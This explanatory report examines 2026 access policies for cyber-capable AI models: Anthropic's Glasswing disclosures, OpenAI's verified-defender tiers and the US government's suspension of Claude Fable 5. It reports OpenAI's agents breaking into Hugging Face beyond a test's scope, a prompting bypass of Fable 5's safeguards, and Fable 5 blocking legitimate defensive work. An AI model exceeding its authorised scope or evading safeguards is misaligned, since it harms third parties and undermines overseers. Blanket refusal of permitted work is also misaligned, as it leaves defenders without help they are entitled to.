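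Suppose Anthropic finds the flaw in Folio in May. It writes a document with the flaw's location, a description, the steps to reproduce it and a severity rating of "low", and publishes only the document's hash. In August it publishes the document, and anyone can recalculate the hash. If Anthropic had changed "low" to "critical" in the meantime, the two hashes would not match.

A matching hash does not show that the flaw was real or serious, or prove when it was discovered. The date beside each entry comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated or published the hash. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, equivalent to about a fifth of the candidates. It does not cover the flaws that Glasswing's partners found in their own products.

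Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company never removes a hash, even when it withdraws the finding. This makes it harder to hide mistakes. The same page explains that three totals, including the number of reports sent, were lower in November than in October because Anthropic had discovered that many of the reported findings duplicated its other findings. The correction is to Anthropic's credit, but the October totals were too high.

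### Companies and volunteers

Organisations that search their own code have moved much faster. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month, according to Anthropic's May update. Cloudflare, which runs services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, almost three times as many as Anthropic then knew had been patched across 281 open-source projects.

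Firefox is also open source, so public code is not the main difference. Mozilla's paid Firefox developers know the code, decide when to ship an update and can start work without first judging a stranger's report. Many smaller projects depend on volunteers, who must read each report, decide whether the problem matters and write the patch in their spare time.

Companies used Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks through Anthropic's Claude Security product. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code. The flaws may have been easier than those in the open-source scan, but the comparison also suggests that having staff to make repairs matters more than having the strongest model.

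Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to slow down. They were already dealing with a flood of poor reports that other people had generated with AI. Slowing down gives maintainers time to write good patches, but it also gives others more time to find the same flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written nearly five months into the project, counts 18 published findings that had a patch before Anthropic reported them. In those cases, the other finder seems to have been a defender.

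Anthropic said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. In August it set up a $35 million fund for open-source security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Like most of its earlier help, the fund consists of Claude credits. Credits can relieve the shortage of people only if the model does work that maintainers would otherwise do, such as writing patches they can accept with little checking.

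### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) recounts accepting an offer of access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation, signing a contract and waiting for weeks. Eventually someone who already had access ran the model on curl and sent him the results.

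The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, judged three to be false positives, and considered the fifth an ordinary bug. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had, so he concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing".

Those AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to 10 months, including probably a dozen or more for published vulnerabilities, so the easier bugs had been fixed before Mythos searched the code. Stenberg says Mythos may do better elsewhere, and that any project that has not used AI tools will probably find a huge number of flaws with them. His experience is good evidence that Mythos added little for a well-searched program, but much weaker evidence about what it would add for neglected ones.

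Six months later curl joined another Anthropic service, which scans open-source projects automatically. The service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and following the advice in the remaining one would have created the flaw it described.

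Stenberg does not know which model the service uses. He thought the reports were high quality but labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. He may leave the programme if the findings stay this trivial. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to study an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote.

The five confirmed flaws are also evidence on whether defenders can find every vulnerability in a program. Curl, one of the world's most heavily inspected programs, still had vulnerabilities after the search in May. But they were minor, and some may have been introduced since then, because curl's developers make about 11 changes a day.

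### Disputed counts and ratings

Garrity's first complaint is that Anthropic's figures are inconsistent. In June the dashboard announcement mentioned 88 advisories, but the ledger showed only 27 fixed flaws. The ledger also left out the one flaw that Anthropic's original announcement had identified by number, which now appears on the dashboard. In his later count, the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202.

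Timing could explain part of the gap, because Anthropic reveals a finding only when its disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after the patch. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had compiled the ledger with AI and not checked it enough. The duplicates that Anthropic removed in November partly support his criticism.

His second complaint is about severity ratings. Among findings that both sides had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's earlier evidence was more favorable. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that paid experts agreed exactly with Claude's rating on 89% of 198 findings. By May, reviewers had confirmed only 62% of a larger sample of 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical.

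Maintainers may rate a flaw lower because they know attackers can rarely reach the affected code. Their standards also differ, and Stenberg's team has deliberately raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability. Still, outside experts and maintainers both found that Claude exaggerated the severity of flaws. Anthropic allowed for this in its May update, where it expected nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 open-source flaws that Claude rated high or critical to deserve that rating.

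In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) doubts the whole account, complaining that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses the complaint about trust, since outsiders can check findings as Anthropic reveals them. But they can't use it to check the 10,000 flaws that partners reported finding in their own software.

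Schneier also says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. A reader, Chris Drake, replied that Schneier could not know this without the data he was complaining about.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a study of public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing. It puts the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations published 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but they were also spending far more on searching. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

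A test by the security startup AISLE supports that possibility. According to the R Street Institute, all eight inexpensive open-weight models that AISLE tested detected a FreeBSD flaw Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. However, AISLE gave the models the relevant code, and recognising a flaw in a short passage is easier than deciding where to look in millions of lines.

Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's main improvements are fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity. The claim about severity is hard to reconcile with the maintainers' ratings. I think the model's ability to write exploits was a stronger reason to restrict it than its ability to find flaws, since Anthropic's critics mostly dispute the latter.

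### The end after 63 days

Anthropic said in April that it needed better safeguards before releasing a model of this class to everyone. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards that were strong enough, and on 2 June it repeated that it had not yet developed them. On 9 June, after a restricted phase of 63 days, it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards. A US government order soon interrupted access.

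Anthropic could have finished its safeguards in that week, but it more likely changed what it required of them. In June it said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. According to its August account, Fable 5 simply blocked dual-use cyber work. That removes much of the need for precision, but it also means refusing legitimate requests from defenders. None of Anthropic's announcements in April, May or June includes a test outsiders could use to judge when the safeguards were good enough.

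Anthropic did not base the release date on the progress of repairs either. Eighteen days before the release, it knew of patches for only 6% of the open-source flaws it had reported. Most of the others were still unpatched, so users of the affected software depended on Fable 5's safeguards to stop attackers from using the model to find and exploit them.

Anthropic kept checks on access to the less restricted models. In August, it let business customers run Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on their own code through Claude Security. These customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot ask the model for an exploit. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals and said that Glasswing's members would move to one of them, Specialized Access.

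## OpenAI's access tiers for verified defenders

OpenAI began using access levels in February, before Anthropic introduced its three levels for security professionals in October. OpenAI releases its general models widely with safeguards, then loosens them for people who prove who they are and what work they do. It mostly decides which requests a model will answer and for whom, whereas Anthropic, under Glasswing, decided which organisations could use Mythos Preview at all.

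OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview from the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), security testing suggested that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. If so, OpenAI was relying on safeguards to contain roughly the same ability that Anthropic contained by restricting access.

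### Two layers of refusal

OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords. Separate programs called classifiers block requests that look like misuse. Both layers make mistakes because the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code".

For a verified user, OpenAI can switch off the classifiers or offer a different model with extra training to refuse less and do more advanced security work.

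### From February to November

| 2026 | Model or tier | Who could use it | What it unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Trusted Access for Cyber | People who verified their identity, and some teams by invitation | Fewer blocks on security work |
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers | Fewer refusals, and analysis of programs without their source code |
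| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | Fewer refusals in specialised work |
| August | Daybreak Blue | Approved people and organisations | GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers |
| August | Daybreak Red | Those whose approved work includes attack testing or advanced research | GPT-5.6-Cyber, which has extra training in writing exploits |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | A wide release, with a small group of testers for the strongest cyber functions | For the testers, finding and exploiting unknown flaws with little guidance |
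| November | GPT-6 Cyber | A few Red customers, then all of them within weeks | More advanced flaw research and exploit writing |

OpenAI announced its plan for access tiers in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), before it had decided which functions to offer everyone. In April it planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios reported in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) that US government agencies could not use GPT-5.4-Cyber at first.

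The May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly reduced refusals. In June OpenAI released a full version that was also more capable. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that this version turned 39.5% of a set of known flaws into working exploits, compared with 26% for the ordinary GPT-5.5.

Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical", the level above "High" on its scale of cyber risk. In *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, Fried (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive who says Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also interrupt harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security. It acknowledged that holding back the strongest functions would prevent some legitimate defensive work.

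GPT-6 Cyber has the same Critical rating. Shao reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox and to build exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

Google restricted initial access to its frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, when it announced the model on 30 September. It has since begun giving vetted defenders a version without cyber guardrails through its Fairwind programme, according to Shao.

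### What OpenAI checks and records

Individuals go through government ID and "know your customer" checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. In April, companies applied through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI also requires legal attestations and limits users to approved work. Since 1 September, individuals have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, which makes a stolen password much less useful. Those without one go back to ordinary access.

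Some OpenAI customers can ask the company to keep no copy of their prompts or the model's replies. Daybreak access does not include this by default. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, and checks that work without stored data examine each interaction separately. The company is testing a way to check across interactions without keeping the data.

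Stored sessions help OpenAI catch customers who are preparing attacks, but they may also contain details of unpatched flaws. That makes them worth stealing, like the reports that the EU's rules require.

Identity checks also don't stop a model from exceeding its instructions. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in which OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI added a simulation of the incident to GPT-6 Cyber's training and increased monitoring for rule-breaking.

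### How many requests each model completes

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the company's own figures from an internal test of advanced security requests, such as linking several exploits together, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
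| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference on this test, so nearly all of Sol's remaining refusals must come from its training. Blue could still be useful, because the test leaves out most of the work it is for, such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. TechRadar could not verify the figures, and its article *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes the requests as ordinary code analysis, which makes Blue look worse than it probably is.

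Developers should want a high completion rate, but they should also want the model to refuse work outside a customer's authorisation. The completion rate doesn't measure this, since a model that helped every criminal would score 100%. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI cites internal results showing that GPT-6 Cyber improved at refusing such work.

In August, Red customers got a more permissive model, but it wasn't always more skilled. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on some of OpenAI's tests but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports. By November the gap in skill was clearer. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber does better than Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse.

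### Who chooses the defenders

OpenAI presented its April expansion as an alternative to a short list of partners. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI says it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective checks that it could increasingly automate. Sixteen days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go to "critical cyber defenders", as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*. By November OpenAI was choosing a few customers from a group it had already vetted.

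This is only a partial reversal. The April announcement also said that more permissive models would need tighter controls, and Daybreak Blue still resembles the open system OpenAI described. But an identity check doesn't determine which approved Red customers get GPT-6 Cyber immediately and which have to wait. Someone at OpenAI made that choice, and Shao does not report the criteria.

One argument for starting with a few important defenders is that each can protect many people. A company that makes an operating system, for example, can protect millions with one patch. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) gives priority to businesses whose work protects thousands or millions of others. In *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models*, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, similarly calls for the strongest tools to go first to the most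 capable and impactful defenders.

A small group is also easier to watch. At the leak rates estimated earlier for Microsoft's partners, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 4 to 11% for 50 members and 88% or more for 3,000. The comparison is rough, because Microsoft's partners are companies and many Daybreak members are individuals. Still, a company that admits thousands of people should expect some misuse and plan to detect it.

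One reason to give many defenders access is that a developer doesn't know everyone who needs it. Four Comcast employees writing for Aspen Digital point out that no single company knows all the technology that power grids, phone networks and factories depend on. A hand-picked list will therefore leave gaps, and it can also give the chosen companies an advantage over their competitors. OpenAI adds that criminals don't need the best model to do harm, so defenders still waiting for access may face attackers who already have a good enough one.

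Aspen Digital's paper calls for public answers to five questions: who is eligible, what participants must do, how access widens, who coordinates the process and who sets the rules. BSA asks for a voluntary process that is structured, transparent and aligned across countries. OpenAI does fairly well on participants' duties, since it publishes its main checks and prohibited uses. It does worse on eligibility for its newest models, and it still writes and applies the rules itself.

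Both proposals come from interested parties. Comcast would probably qualify under its employees' criteria, which favour organisations whose disruption would harm security, the economy or public safety. BSA represents software companies, which would be among the first to get access. Both groups are still right to call for published rules, which would let an excluded hospital or competitor see why it was turned down. But neither proposal includes a direct test of whether applicants can fix the vulnerabilities they find.

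### What small defenders can absorb

OpenAI acknowledges that many small hospitals, school districts and water companies cannot run these models themselves, so it plans to reach them through security companies and other intermediaries. Ordinary members may not pass their access on to customers, but since June approved partners have been allowed to build GPT-5.5 into their products while keeping direct control of the model. OpenAI extended this arrangement in August, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) names Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike among the companies involved.

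A hospital can benefit from better attack detection this way, but it still has to install its suppliers' patches, and finding flaws faster means more patches to install.

Small software companies can do more because they can change their own code. By June, OpenAI's tool Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. People had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and OpenAI's software had automatically classified more than 500,000 as fixed. These totals don't show how many of the flaws were serious, but they suggest that many developers can use a scanner that also proposes repairs. OpenAI does not recommend its most permissive models for most defenders.

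Volunteer maintainers have the least spare time. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme therefore pays security researchers to check findings and prepare patches before maintainers see them. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Daybreak* page as it appeared in August and on 1 November.

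| | August | 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 41 | 65 |
| Findings | 858 | 1,885 |
| Patches written | 263 | 661 |
| Patches accepted by maintainers | 143 | 458 |

Accepted patches rose from 17% of findings to 24%. Anthropic knew of patches for about 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects by November. The two rates measure different things, and OpenAI's projects agreed to take part, so their maintainers may have been unusually willing to accept patches. The comparison still suggests that sending a checked patch works better than sending a report. The difference between findings and accepted patches roughly doubled, from 715 to 1,427, although some of those findings may be false or trivial.

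OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, community banks, nonprofits, maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. Like Anthropic's credits, the subsidy pays for model use but not for the staff that many of these groups lack. OpenAI lists $17 million in credits and direct support for open-source security.

Independent researchers and small testing companies may have the skill to use an exploit-writing model well but lack the size or status to be among the first customers. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers think Blue's limits put them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Being left out puts this group at a serious disadvantage. For them, a record of finding flaws and helping to fix them would be a better test for access than the number of people an employer serves.

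Defenders outside the United States depend partly on their governments' relations with OpenAI. By June OpenAI had set up partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions, and was working with the British government. None of these partners is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Individuals there may be able to apply on their own, but a national response team would have less help protecting the hospitals and power companies that cannot use the models directly.

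The amount of work each group can absorb is therefore a reason to give wide access to tools that find and fix flaws, and narrower access to tools that write exploits. It is a much weaker reason to choose defenders by size.

### When a function should leave its tier

OpenAI can keep an access tier indefinitely by putting each new model into it, whereas a disclosure deadline falls on a known date. Some functions have moved to more widely available tiers. In June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* listed malware analysis among the riskier tasks for which defenders might need GPT-5.5-Cyber. Two months later, OpenAI listed malware analysis as a use of Daybreak Blue. This could partly be a change of wording.

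GPT-5.6-Cyber became available to all Red customers on 5 November, 87 days after its launch, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber the same day, so it may have widened access to the older model because a stronger one had replaced it. The wider access is therefore weak evidence that the older model had become safe for everyone.

Finding no misuse among verified users would be weak evidence that a function is safe to open to the public. Suppose OpenAI monitored 3,000 of them closely enough to notice any misuse and found none. The true rate of misuse could still be as high as one in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), which would mean 1,000 attackers among a million users. The rate would probably be higher among the public than among verified users, because identity checks keep some attackers out.

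Better evidence would come from testing what attackers can already do without OpenAI. If an open-weight model with its guardrails removed can perform a task about as cheaply and reliably as OpenAI's model, restricting that task mainly hinders defenders. Outside researchers could run this test for each task, since anyone can download the open-weight model.

OpenAI could also publish both results of its refusal test, which measures how often a model helps with authorised work and how often it refuses nearly identical requests from attackers. If a function passes the test, OpenAI could release it to everyone with its safeguards in place, even if no open-weight model can match it.

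For exploit writing, it also matters whether flaws have been fixed. After users have installed the fixes, developers could run the same model on important programs again to check whether it still finds serious flaws. The Linux kernel would have failed this test in November, with 588 newly found flaws. The Vanguard USA relays a report that developers had patched all the flaws OpenAI disclosed, while UA.News mentions only 304 critical Linux findings that OpenAI had sent with proposed fixes. Even if The Vanguard USA's account is right, patches to the kernel's source code still have to reach the machines that run it.

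## Government review: the 30-day window and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly chose their own partners and release dates, but in 2026 the US government began to influence both. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the White House opposed expanding Glasswing in the spring, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. On 2 June President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary review of new models. Ten days later, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off a model it had already released.

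### What the order sets up

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to create a voluntary framework and a classified set of tests for models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A model above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the president's cyber and science advisers, defence officials and the head of CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks.

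Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Officials are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

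This part of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence. A developer that declines to take part breaks no rule, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that such a developer may find it harder to win government contracts.

The NSA has the expertise to judge exploits, but it kept EternalBlue secret. The order calls for limits on how the government may use a developer's model. Because the terms are not public, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA may use a model to find flaws and then keep them secret.

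### Thirty days before what?

Under the executive order, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reads the order the same way, but JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) places the 30 days before public release. Under the order's wording, the government gets the model first, then the partners, then everyone else. The order does not specify how long the partners have it before public release.

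Suppose a developer gives the government a model on 1 September and uses the full 30 days. Under the order's wording, only the partners get it on 1 October, and if they have it to themselves for 60 days, the public waits until 30 November. If JURIST were right, the public could have it on 1 October instead. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a single day and still follow the order.

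The difference matters because most of the companies that can repair software do not have the model during the 30 days. Agencies could use the time to search their own systems, but they would depend on the software's makers to fix much of what they found. The 30 days mainly let the government observe the model. The period for repairs starts when the partners get the model, and nobody has said how long it should last.

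### From 90 days to 30

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that in May Trump abandoned a draft that would have given the government 90 days instead of 30. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* reports that he changed his mind after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser.

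This explains why the draft failed, but not why its replacement set the window at 30 days. The order gives no reason for the number, and no official appears to have publicly offered one based on, for example, how long the tests take or how fast companies can fix the problems found. The figure looks more like a compromise with the industry than an estimate of the time needed for testing and repairs.

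### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, more than seven weeks before the framework was due. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Everyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central demand that Anthropic obtain an individual licence before making either model available in any other country or to any foreign person anywhere. This covered foreigners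 inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The Miami Herald reports that the government was using powers from a 2018 export-control law for the first time. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

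Export controls were a poor fit for the worry that someone might misuse Fable 5 for cyberattacks, because that person could be American. Under the letter, a hospital in France would have needed a licence to use the model, but a criminal in Ohio would not. The criminal lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users needed a licence. The letter also took Mythos 5 away from defenders whom Anthropic had already vetted.

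### Two accounts of the bypass

Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing launch partner, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards on cybersecurity work. The government and Anthropic disagree about how much this mattered.

The government claims that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that officials also claimed Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

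Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a process set out in law, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 before its launch and approved it.

Anthropic later reported that many less capable models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

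The main question is whether the bypass gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic's answer is more specific than the government's because it names the models Anthropic tested. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and its tests may have the same weakness as AISLE's, which gave the models the relevant code. The government had not published its order or its reasons when Just Security examined the case. Officials also had to judge quickly whether a bypass that worked for minor tasks could be extended to dangerous ones. Anthropic's later tests of the same flaws do not settle that question.

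If the government did approve Fable 5 in advance, its testers missed something that outside companies found by the third day after launch. That is a reason to have several groups test a model's safeguards before release, and to agree beforehand on how to respond if someone later finds a bypass.

### What changed before the return

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) puts their number at roughly 100 and notes that nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, so some accounts put the length of its suspension at 18 days and others at 19.

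Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means a controlled product reaches people who should not have it.

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, and Fable 5 then passes the request to a weaker model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a testing unit in the Commerce Department, which had acted against the old safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

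Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to supply staff and computing power for tests. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to rate how serious a bypass is. The scale has four criteria: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others can learn the technique. Such a scale would have required both sides of the argument in June to say what they thought the bypass added to existing tools, though it would not have ended the argument.

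Anthropic built and tested the new classifier within 18 days, so it could probably have fixed the bypass before launch if someone had found it early in a 30-day review. This modestly supports 30 days as a period for testing safeguards, but it is only one case, and Anthropic was fixing its own software. We can infer little from it about how long other companies need to patch the flaws a model finds.

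The government's influence also continued after the export controls ended. On the day Lutnick withdrew them, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials on access to Mythos 5 for the remaining Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

### GPT-5.6 waits for approval

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, but released it to only a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying it limited the preview at the government's request and told officials who was taking part. Altman called this "bad news". By 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

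No one has reported that the government sent OpenAI an export-control letter, and the government's review framework did not yet exist. In its quoted statements, OpenAI also didn't name any repair or test that had to be finished before the wider release. The partners had the model early, but it's unclear what they needed to do in that time.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now in effect runs a licensing system. The center says OpenAI had every reason to comply because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls the system a "de facto licensing regime" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

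The legal position is less clear. The clause that rules out licensing covers only what that section of the order authorises, and the letter to Anthropic relied on a separate law. OpenAI was already restricting its cyber models by choice. Still, a request puts more pressure on a company whose rival has just lost its newest product overnight. Nobody outside the government knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

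### A framework that few have read

The White House said it had completed the framework by its 1 August deadline. It showed the framework to selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it. The order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

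What the public knows comes from people briefed on the meetings. The right-hand column below follows Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

| | In the order | In the framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
| Government's turn | Up to 30 days before release to partners | A 30-day review before release, of models as close to public release as possible |
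| Who is in charge | The NSA director designates models | Officials from several agencies carry out the review |
| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose together | Unclear |
| Security | Confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insiders | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |

Reviewing a nearly finished model lets officials test the safeguards the public will get, but leaves the developer less time to change anything. The limits on employees address a different risk, which comes from companies' own use of unreleased models. Nolan notes that earlier proposals often overlooked this use, and that an unreleased model played a part in the break-in by OpenAI's agents over the summer.

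The framework leaves out open-weight models and reportedly states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. But review before release matters most for these models, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

The best argument for the exclusion is that a voluntary American review would not reach the Chinese companies that make many of the strongest open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), says it "was never going to be the right tool" for them. Reviewing only American open models could slow their developers without removing the danger. But some of those developers worry that exclusion will hurt them because customers will prefer closed models with the government's approval. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework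 to open models.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

Some secrecy is easy to defend, because a developer who knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worry American agencies. A Semafor columnist says the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start, which could help with both attack and defence and is worth keeping private. The columnist also doubts there is much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe.

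These are reasons to hide the test questions and some of the results, but not to keep a company from knowing how long a review can last or how to appeal. De Mooy points out that export rules have included public thresholds for decades, such as encryption key length or processor performance, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

She would publish what triggers a review and let developers release a model when the review period ends, unless the government cites a specific legal power to stop them. Officials would have to give written reasons, developers could appeal to another authority, and the public would get yearly figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews.

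A published threshold can also fail. Earlier rules and bills set thresholds for training compute, at 10²⁶ operations in the United States and 10²⁵ in the EU. De Mooy notes that developers can structure their training to stay below such a threshold, and that further training that takes little compute can add dangerous abilities without crossing it. She would therefore use a threshold only to decide which models need a closer look.

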